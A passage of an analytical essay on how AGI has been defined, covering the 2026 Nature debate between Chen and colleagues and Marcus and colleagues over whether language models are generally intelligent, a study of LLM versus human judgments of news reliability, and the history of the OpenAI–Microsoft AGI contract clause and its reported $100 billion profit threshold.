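OpenAI's charter, by contrast, makes a promise that depends on what "AGI" means. If a safety-conscious project that shares OpenAI's values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI commits to stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Nobody can estimate that chance without knowing what would count as success, so Marcus's complaint applies most strongly to such commitments.

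### The exchange in *Nature*

In February 2026 four researchers at the University of California San Diego renewed the claim that AGI has arrived. They were Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, and their fields range from philosophy to machine learning. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, answered yes. Erika Johnson, who wrote the university's account of their article, describes an argument that runs roughly as follows:

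1. General intelligence consists of breadth, meaning ability in many domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance within them.
2. Individual people have general intelligence, although nobody is perfect or can do everything. It therefore cannot require perfection or universal mastery.
3. It does not require a human-like brain, a body or superhuman ability. The physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech, and his intelligence was not in doubt.
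4. We judge people's intelligence by increasingly demanding evidence of what they can do, and we should judge machines in the same way. The first tier is basic literacy and conversation, the second is expert work such as winning olympiad medals, and the third is revolutionary discovery.
5. Leading language models have reached the first two tiers, and few people reach the third. By the standard we apply to people, the models have general intelligence.

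For the first tier, they could point to a March 2025 experiment in which judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73 percent of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. They also answered complaints about invented facts by arguing that people have false memories and biases, yet nobody concludes that people lack intelligence.

Marcus replied in *Nature* with Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro, and published a longer version in his newsletter. They mainly dispute the fourth step. They argue that benchmarks, the standard problem sets used to compare AI systems, test narrow skills under controlled conditions and are easy to game. Years earlier, the chatbot Eugene Goostman had reportedly passed a Turing test through conversational tricks and the gullibility of its judges. Developers now often train systems on the benchmarks themselves or on close imitations. They also cite a study of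 medical AI in which models stayed accurate without key inputs but became unstable after minor changes. A model that gets the right answer without the information a question depends on is presumably using some other clue.

Marcus had emphasized this case in his 2023 reply to Legg, quoting a 2019 paper in which Facebook researchers found that models exploit accidental statistical patterns in test data. He added that companies do not disclose their training data, so outsiders can't tell whether it contains the test answers.

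Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, on the other side, partly agree with Marcus. They note that when a person passes a law exam, we assume a range of related abilities, but that we can't assume this about a model whose training focused on that type of question. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue more broadly that AI is likely to combine superhuman abilities in some domains with subhuman ones in others. This supports Marcus when he discounts a high exam score, but it also weakens his argument from ridiculous mistakes, because an error that would be alarming in a person may tell us little about what else a machine can do.

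The obvious remedy for bad tests is to use problems that nobody could have put into the training data. No model could have memorized a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because none existed. Quattrociocchi and colleagues wrote before that proof, when they could still dismiss AI's mathematical results as rapid recombination of known techniques, sometimes on problems that were merely obscure. That description doesn't fit a problem mathematicians had worked on since 1859. But one proof, however hard, is little evidence of breadth, so their doubt about inferring generality from success in a few areas remains.

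They also cite economic evidence, including the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66 percent over ten years. Johnson reports that Chen and colleagues regard profitability as a possible result of general intelligence, not as part of what it is. Marcus should agree with Chen and colleagues, since he rejects economic definitions of AGI. He could still argue that AGI would have visible economic effects. But Acemoglu's figure is a forecast, and companies can be slow to adopt even a very capable system.

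### The study of news sources

Quattrociocchi and his co-authors rely on an experiment he helped run as evidence that similar outputs can come from different processes. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025), Loru, Nudo and colleagues first gave six language models the homepages of 2,286 English-language news sites and asked whether each site was reliable. They compared the answers with ratings by NewsGuard, a company whose experts assess news outlets. The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85 to 97 percent of the sites that NewsGuard rated unreliable. They did worse on the sites it rated reliable, and two models rated about a third of those unreliable.

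The researchers then gave the models only the web addresses. On a standard accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, Gemini's score fell from 0.86 to 0.78 and GPT's fell from 0.79 to 0.77. The models were apparently relying heavily on what they already associated with each outlet. A person who recognizes a newspaper's name can do the same, though a careful reviewer would also read the page.

In the second part, 50 Italian adults without training in fact-checking followed the same procedure as AI agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Both groups chose and ranked five of six criteria, looked at a site's homepage and up to two articles, and gave a verdict. Both ranked factual accuracy first. After that, the agents favored transparency about ownership, while the people gave more weight to manipulative language and professional writing.

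Quattrociocchi and colleagues contrast cautious people with overconfident models, but this contrast doesn't match their experiment very well. Participants had to answer yes or no on whether a site was reliable, and the main text includes no measure of confidence in that answer. The contrast would support Marcus's demand that an AGI know when to decline, but the published results don't establish that the contrast exists.

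The models and these participants also reached different verdicts. On the 27 sites that both groups assessed, the agents rejected 77 percent of those that people had called reliable. The people's verdicts had no meaningful relation to NewsGuard's, while the agents identified every unreliable site. The agents also took ownership into account, as professional fact-checkers do. Loru and colleagues found that models and untrained people use different criteria, but the models' criteria may have been better for this task. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the numbers may not apply to the systems of late 2026.

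### Whether the process matters

Marcus's 2022 definition describes only what a machine can do. But the longer version of the *Nature* reply that he published in his newsletter has the subtitle "Statistical approximation ≠ general intelligence", which sounds like a rule about how a machine must work.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig distinguish prescriptive criticism, which holds that a system must have the right construction as well as pass the test, from empirical criticism, which holds that a certain construction will never pass the test. If a machine worked entirely by statistical approximation but handled every new situation for decades as flexibly and reliably as people do, an empirical critic would admit being wrong, while a prescriptive critic would still deny that the machine was intelligent.

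The essay has passages that support each reading. Its charge that others confuse approximations of intelligence with "intelligence itself" is prescriptive. But when Quattrociocchi and colleagues explain why processes matter, they mention judgment, error correction and reliable generalization, all of which eventually affect performance. Their pigeon example also involves a difference that performance can reveal. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, and could do it with pictures they had never seen. Nobody thinks the birds could reason about people, but we can show that they couldn't by giving them other tasks, without examining their brains.

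The empirical reading suits Marcus better. In *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, Marcus promises to be satisfied when AI systems have the four properties in his definition, and he sets no conditions on how they work. On this reading, evidence about processes helps predict failures that nobody has tested for yet. Morris and colleagues, who want to define AGI by capabilities rather than processes, also accept that research into how models work internally may eventually provide useful measures.

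The essay does add one requirement missing from the 2022 wording. It lists "autonomous goal-directed behavior" among the original standards for AGI and faults language models for having no persistent goals. Chen and colleagues deny that autonomy contributes to intelligence. OpenAI's charter, which requires systems to be "highly autonomous", is closer to the essay on this point than Marcus's definition is.

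### Who moved the goalposts

Marcus writes that in February 2023 OpenAI still defined AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which he considers reasonably consistent with his own wording, and that there has been "a lot of mission creep ever since". His first example is the charter definition. But OpenAI published the charter in 2018, and The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) quoted the definition on 10 April that year. The charter definition is four years older than Marcus's and almost five years older than the wording from which OpenAI supposedly drifted. OpenAI has used both wordings, and the "generally smarter" version also appears in *Our vision for the future of AGI*.

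The earliest known definition of AGI, which Mark Gubrud gave in 1997, already linked it to work by requiring that a system be useful in industrial and military operations. In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, he explained that such systems need not be conscious or modeled on the brain, as long as they could replace human brains in tasks from running a factory to planning a battle. Gubrud also required general knowledge and reasoning, so his definition combines the cognitive and economic ideas that Marcus wants to keep apart.

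Other early researchers are closer to Marcus. Voss (2002), in *Essentials of general intelligence*, described general intelligence as "the ability to learn anything". Wang and Goertzel, introducing a collection of papers on AGI, emphasized the ability to generalize to fundamentally new areas, but added that the precise definition was part of the field's subject matter. This makes it doubtful that the field had one stable standard for others to abandon.

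Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite Goertzel's survey *Artificial General Intelligence* (2014) for the older understanding of the term. The survey reviews several ways of defining AGI, from mathematical formalisms to approaches inspired by biology. In its abstract, Goertzel also names the Turing test as a relatively straightforward way to assess human-level AGI. Chen and colleagues used that test in 2026. It may well be a bad measure, but one of Marcus's own authorities had already accepted it in 2014.

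Marcus's accusation best fits Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, who dropped the requirement of human-level performance, a change that even Legg's paper objected to. It doesn't fit Legg or the charter. Other people have raised the bar instead of lowering it. Musser recalls that researchers used to redraw the line between people and machines after each advance in AI to keep the two apart, and Agüera y Arcas told him that many people who now say "AGI" mean superintelligence.

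## The OpenAI–Microsoft AGI clause and the $100 billion threshold

The remaining definition on Marcus's list came from a business contract. In December 2024 the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had tied AGI to about $100 billion in profits. Marcus called this absurd. The companies have published summaries of some terms, but the profit threshold is known only from news reports. Other details emerged in 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft went to trial.

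### A license for technology short of AGI

In July 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced that Microsoft would invest $1 billion in it. OpenAI needed money for computing power but did not want to become a product company, so it planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Greg Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI could license any given technology but was not obliged to.

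OpenAI had also capped its first investors' profits at 100 times their investment. The license and the cap had a similar purpose, which was to let investors profit from the steps toward AGI while AGI itself stayed with an organization whose stated mission was to benefit everyone.

For the clause to work, someone had to be able to tell when AGI had arrived. In its announcement, OpenAI described AGI as a system that could match the world's experts in more fields than any one person could master, as if one tool had the talents of Marie Curie, Alan Turing and Bach. The contract, which became public as a trial exhibit, worded its definition differently. *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* quotes it: "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work".

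That is the charter definition, except that the 2019 contract says "a system" where the charter says "systems". The plural leaves room for Marcus's scenario of a separate narrow program for every job, while the contract's wording requires a single system to do most of the work. The contract therefore required more generality than the charter did, whether or not the lawyers intended it.

### Sufficient AGI

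Microsoft invested another $10 billion in 2023, and the companies reportedly added a second condition to their agreement that year, which became known as "sufficient AGI". According to The Information, as quoted by Willison (2026) in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, OpenAI would achieve AGI "only when" it had developed systems with "the ability to generate" all the profit it could ever owe its first backers, including Microsoft. According to documents OpenAI gave investors, that total was about $100 billion.

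So the figure came from what OpenAI owed its investors, not from an estimate of how much an intelligent machine ought to earn. Willison also quotes a 2023 story by the finance columnist Matt Levine, in which OpenAI builds a superintelligence, pays its investors their capped return, says "bye" and goes back to working for humanity. The profit condition would have ensured that OpenAI could afford to pay the investors first.

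Evidence from the trial supports this reading. GeekWire describes a January 2023 memo in which Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, projected a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion. According to a footnote, the figure would grow by 20 percent a year from 2025, roughly doubling within four years. If the AGI threshold followed the same formula, it would have kept rising too, with Microsoft's part alone reaching about $190 billion.

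WIRED reported in 2025 that OpenAI's board could decide on its own that a system met the charter definition, but Microsoft had to agree that the system was sufficient AGI. Microsoft stood to lose access to OpenAI's newer technology. However, The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* cites a source who told The Information that Microsoft would get everything OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it counted as AGI. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, so it is unclear how much Microsoft had at risk up to 2030.

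People who repeated the story often dropped the word "ability". Marcus, for example, wrote of a definition of AGI "as being $100 billions in profits". The omission matters in practice because OpenAI could hardly have earned $100 billion before the 2030s. The Decoder notes that it was losing money and did not expect its first annual profit until 2029. But if OpenAI only had to show that its systems *could* earn that much, it might have made its case years earlier with a new model and a financial forecast. Such forecasts are not very constraining. Smith projected $92 billion about two months after ChatGPT came out, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that the return could just as easily have been zero.

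### The expert panel

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, still controlled by its nonprofit. The restructuring needed Microsoft's approval, and *OpenAI has an AGI problem — and Microsoft just made it worse* puts the cost of missing the year-end deadline at up to $10 billion. This gave Microsoft a strong position to renegotiate. Microsoft had reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early (Fortune, 2025).

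Under the new terms (OpenAI, 2025), an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI did not name the panel's members or say what criteria they would use. Microsoft could now pursue AGI alone or with other partners, and it kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, even after AGI.

Both chief executives had recently belittled the concept of AGI, which their lawyers were negotiating over. According to The Decoder, Altman called AGI "not a super useful term" in August, and in February Nadella dismissed companies' claims to have reached it as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, preferred to aim for a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, and said they would "define what that means" when the time came.

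In February 2026 OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon. To reassure people about their older partnership, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that their contract's definition of AGI, and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it, had not changed (OpenAI, 2026). They didn't state the definition.

This definition probably no longer included the profit condition in its reported form. The 2025 restructuring gave Microsoft a stake of about 27 percent and, as GeekWire reports, removed the caps on its returns. Without a cap, Microsoft's profit entitlement has no maximum, so the companies would have had to keep the old figure as a fixed threshold or drop the condition. Neither the October announcement nor the February statement mentions $100 billion.

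### The April 2026 agreement

On 27 April 2026 the companies changed the contract again. According to OpenAI (2026), its payments to Microsoft would now continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The official announcements of October 2025 and April 2026 compare as follows:

| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's license to models and products | Through 2032, but exclusive only until AGI | Through 2032, non-exclusive |
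| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Cloud services | Microsoft's Azure has exclusive rights to OpenAI's programming interface until AGI | OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud provider |

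OpenAI did not publish the percentage or the cap. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* gives the share as 20 percent of revenue, and The Information reported a cap of $38 billion.

The April announcement does not mention AGI. Willison inferred from the phrase about technology progress that the clause was dead, "as far as I can tell". GeekWire, reporting on the trial testimony of Microsoft's technology chief, states as fact that the companies removed the clause, and says it could have cut Microsoft off from future models. That description fits the earlier contract better, because Microsoft had already secured access to those models in October. By April, Microsoft stood to lose its exclusivity, its access to research methods and its share of OpenAI's revenue if AGI was verified. The closest thing to official confirmation is Brockman's remark in September 2026 that AGI no longer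 triggered anything in a contract.

### The iPhone argument

Marcus responded to The Information's report in *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, around the start of 2025. He wrote that the profit definition dismissed "any reference to cognition" and that, by this standard, Apple's iPhones had achieved AGI long ago. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. Suppose that anything that generates $100 billion in profits is AGI.
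2. The iPhone has generated more than $100 billion in profits.
3. The iPhone would then be AGI.
4. The iPhone is obviously not AGI, so the definition is wrong.

The second step is well supported. Apple reported net income of about $95 billion for its 2021 financial year and about $100 billion for 2022. It doesn't publish profits for each product, but the iPhone accounted for slightly more than half of its sales in both years. If the iPhone also brought in the same share of profits, it made about $100 billion in those two years alone, and Apple has sold it since 2007.

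If the definition was meant only for AI systems, it excludes phones but still includes narrow AI programs. A program that does nothing except choose which advertisements to show people is about as general as a chess engine, but it would meet the threshold if it earned its owner $100 billion.

The definition can also wrongly exclude a machine. Suppose a laboratory builds a machine with all four of the properties Marcus requires and gives it away. Under a rule based on past profits, the machine would not count as AGI because it has earned nothing, even though its abilities would be the same if the laboratory charged a thousand dollars a month for it. A rule based on the "ability to generate" profits handles this case better, since the laboratory could have charged for the machine.

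But even a system's ability to make a profit depends on more than its capabilities. If several rivals released equally good systems in the same week, competition might push the price down so far that none of them could earn $100 billion. Profit also depends on costs, so cheaper chips could make a system profitable without making it smarter. At the trial, a Microsoft executive put the company's total spending related to OpenAI, including infrastructure and hosting, at "upwards of $100 billion" by June 2026.

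As an argument against defining AGI by profit alone, then, Marcus's example works.

### Whether OpenAI and Microsoft had such a definition

The first step of Marcus's argument is the weak one because it treats profit as sufficient for AGI. The Information wrote that OpenAI would achieve AGI "only when" its systems could generate the profits, which means only that profit is necessary. Willison makes the same mistake when he paraphrases the condition as AGI being "whenever" the systems can generate $100 billion.

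The companies apparently never adopted the definition that Marcus refuted. According to The Decoder's summary, the contract still required systems that outperform humans at most commercially valuable work, and the profit threshold was "one key addition". An iPhone and the advertising program would both fail that requirement because neither can do most human work.

Marcus's complaint about cognition needs a similar correction. Neither condition mentions cognition, but a machine would need a great deal of cognitive ability to do most human work, so the contract did not leave cognition out altogether.

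The example of the free machine still holds after this correction. A second condition can only make AGI harder to reach, and a machine that outperformed people at most work might still make too little profit because of competition or high costs. Marcus would have had a stronger argument if he had said that the clause could fail to count a real AGI as AGI.

Marcus also wrote that the companies were "considering" the profit definition. According to The Information, they had agreed to it in 2023 and in December 2024 were considering whether to remove the AGI clause. This mistake weakened his case, since a signed agreement is more serious than a proposal. But he also described OpenAI as shifting toward a definition "purely in terms of profits", when the threshold appeared only in an undisclosed contract and OpenAI's public charter had not changed.

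### What a contract needs

Willison partly defends the companies. He writes that if a contract depends on knowing when somebody has achieved AGI, it needs "something a little more concrete" than the charter definition. Marcus's definition, which sets no error rate, would be no better for this purpose. Two companies with billions of dollars at stake could argue for years over whether a system was resourceful enough.

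Contracts also often define words for their own purposes, as when a lease counts Saturday as a business day. On this view, the $100 billion threshold set the point at which investors had received enough and had no bearing on what intelligence is.

The first problem with this defense is that the reported condition was not very concrete. An accountant can check whether a company has earned $100 billion, but whether it is *able* to earn that much is a matter of judgment, and OpenAI and Microsoft would have had opposing interests in that judgment. The October 2025 terms openly relied on judgment by giving the decision to experts, much as Marcus and Brundage left their bet to a panel.

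The second problem is that OpenAI had used the word "AGI" in a promise to the public. In 2019 it announced that it would license *pre-AGI* technology to Microsoft. After 2023, if the reports are right, a machine that nearly everyone would call AGI could still have counted as pre-AGI because it was not profitable enough, and Microsoft would have kept its rights to it. People who had read only the charter and the 2019 announcement would not have known this, because they had not seen the contract.

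### Early declarations

In the same post, Marcus warned about a "premature declaration of victory, through redefinition". He was writing about Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, but the warning might seem to apply to the profit clause too, since the clause also redefined AGI and OpenAI had a strong financial reason to declare AGI early. Under the October 2025 terms, for instance, a verified declaration would have ended OpenAI's payments to Microsoft.

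The profit condition worked against that incentive. Under the charter definition alone, OpenAI's board could have declared AGI whenever it was willing to defend the decision. After 2023 OpenAI also had to show that its systems could generate about $100 billion, and it reportedly needed Microsoft to agree. The expert panel later added an outside check. As a second condition, the profit definition made AGI harder to declare, although Marcus lists it among the ways people have made AGI easier to reach.

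His warning applies better to what happened after the clause was removed. Brockman welcomed reporters to the "AGI era" on 3 September 2026, a little over four months after the April agreement. OpenAI no longer stood to gain anything from Microsoft by claiming AGI, but it also didn't have to convince a panel. Under the October terms, independent experts would have reviewed GPT-6 Astra if OpenAI had formally declared it AGI, and a fifth of OpenAI's revenue would have depended on their decision. Siegler concludes that "AGI" has become a marketing term and that OpenAI now has nothing to lose by using it as one.
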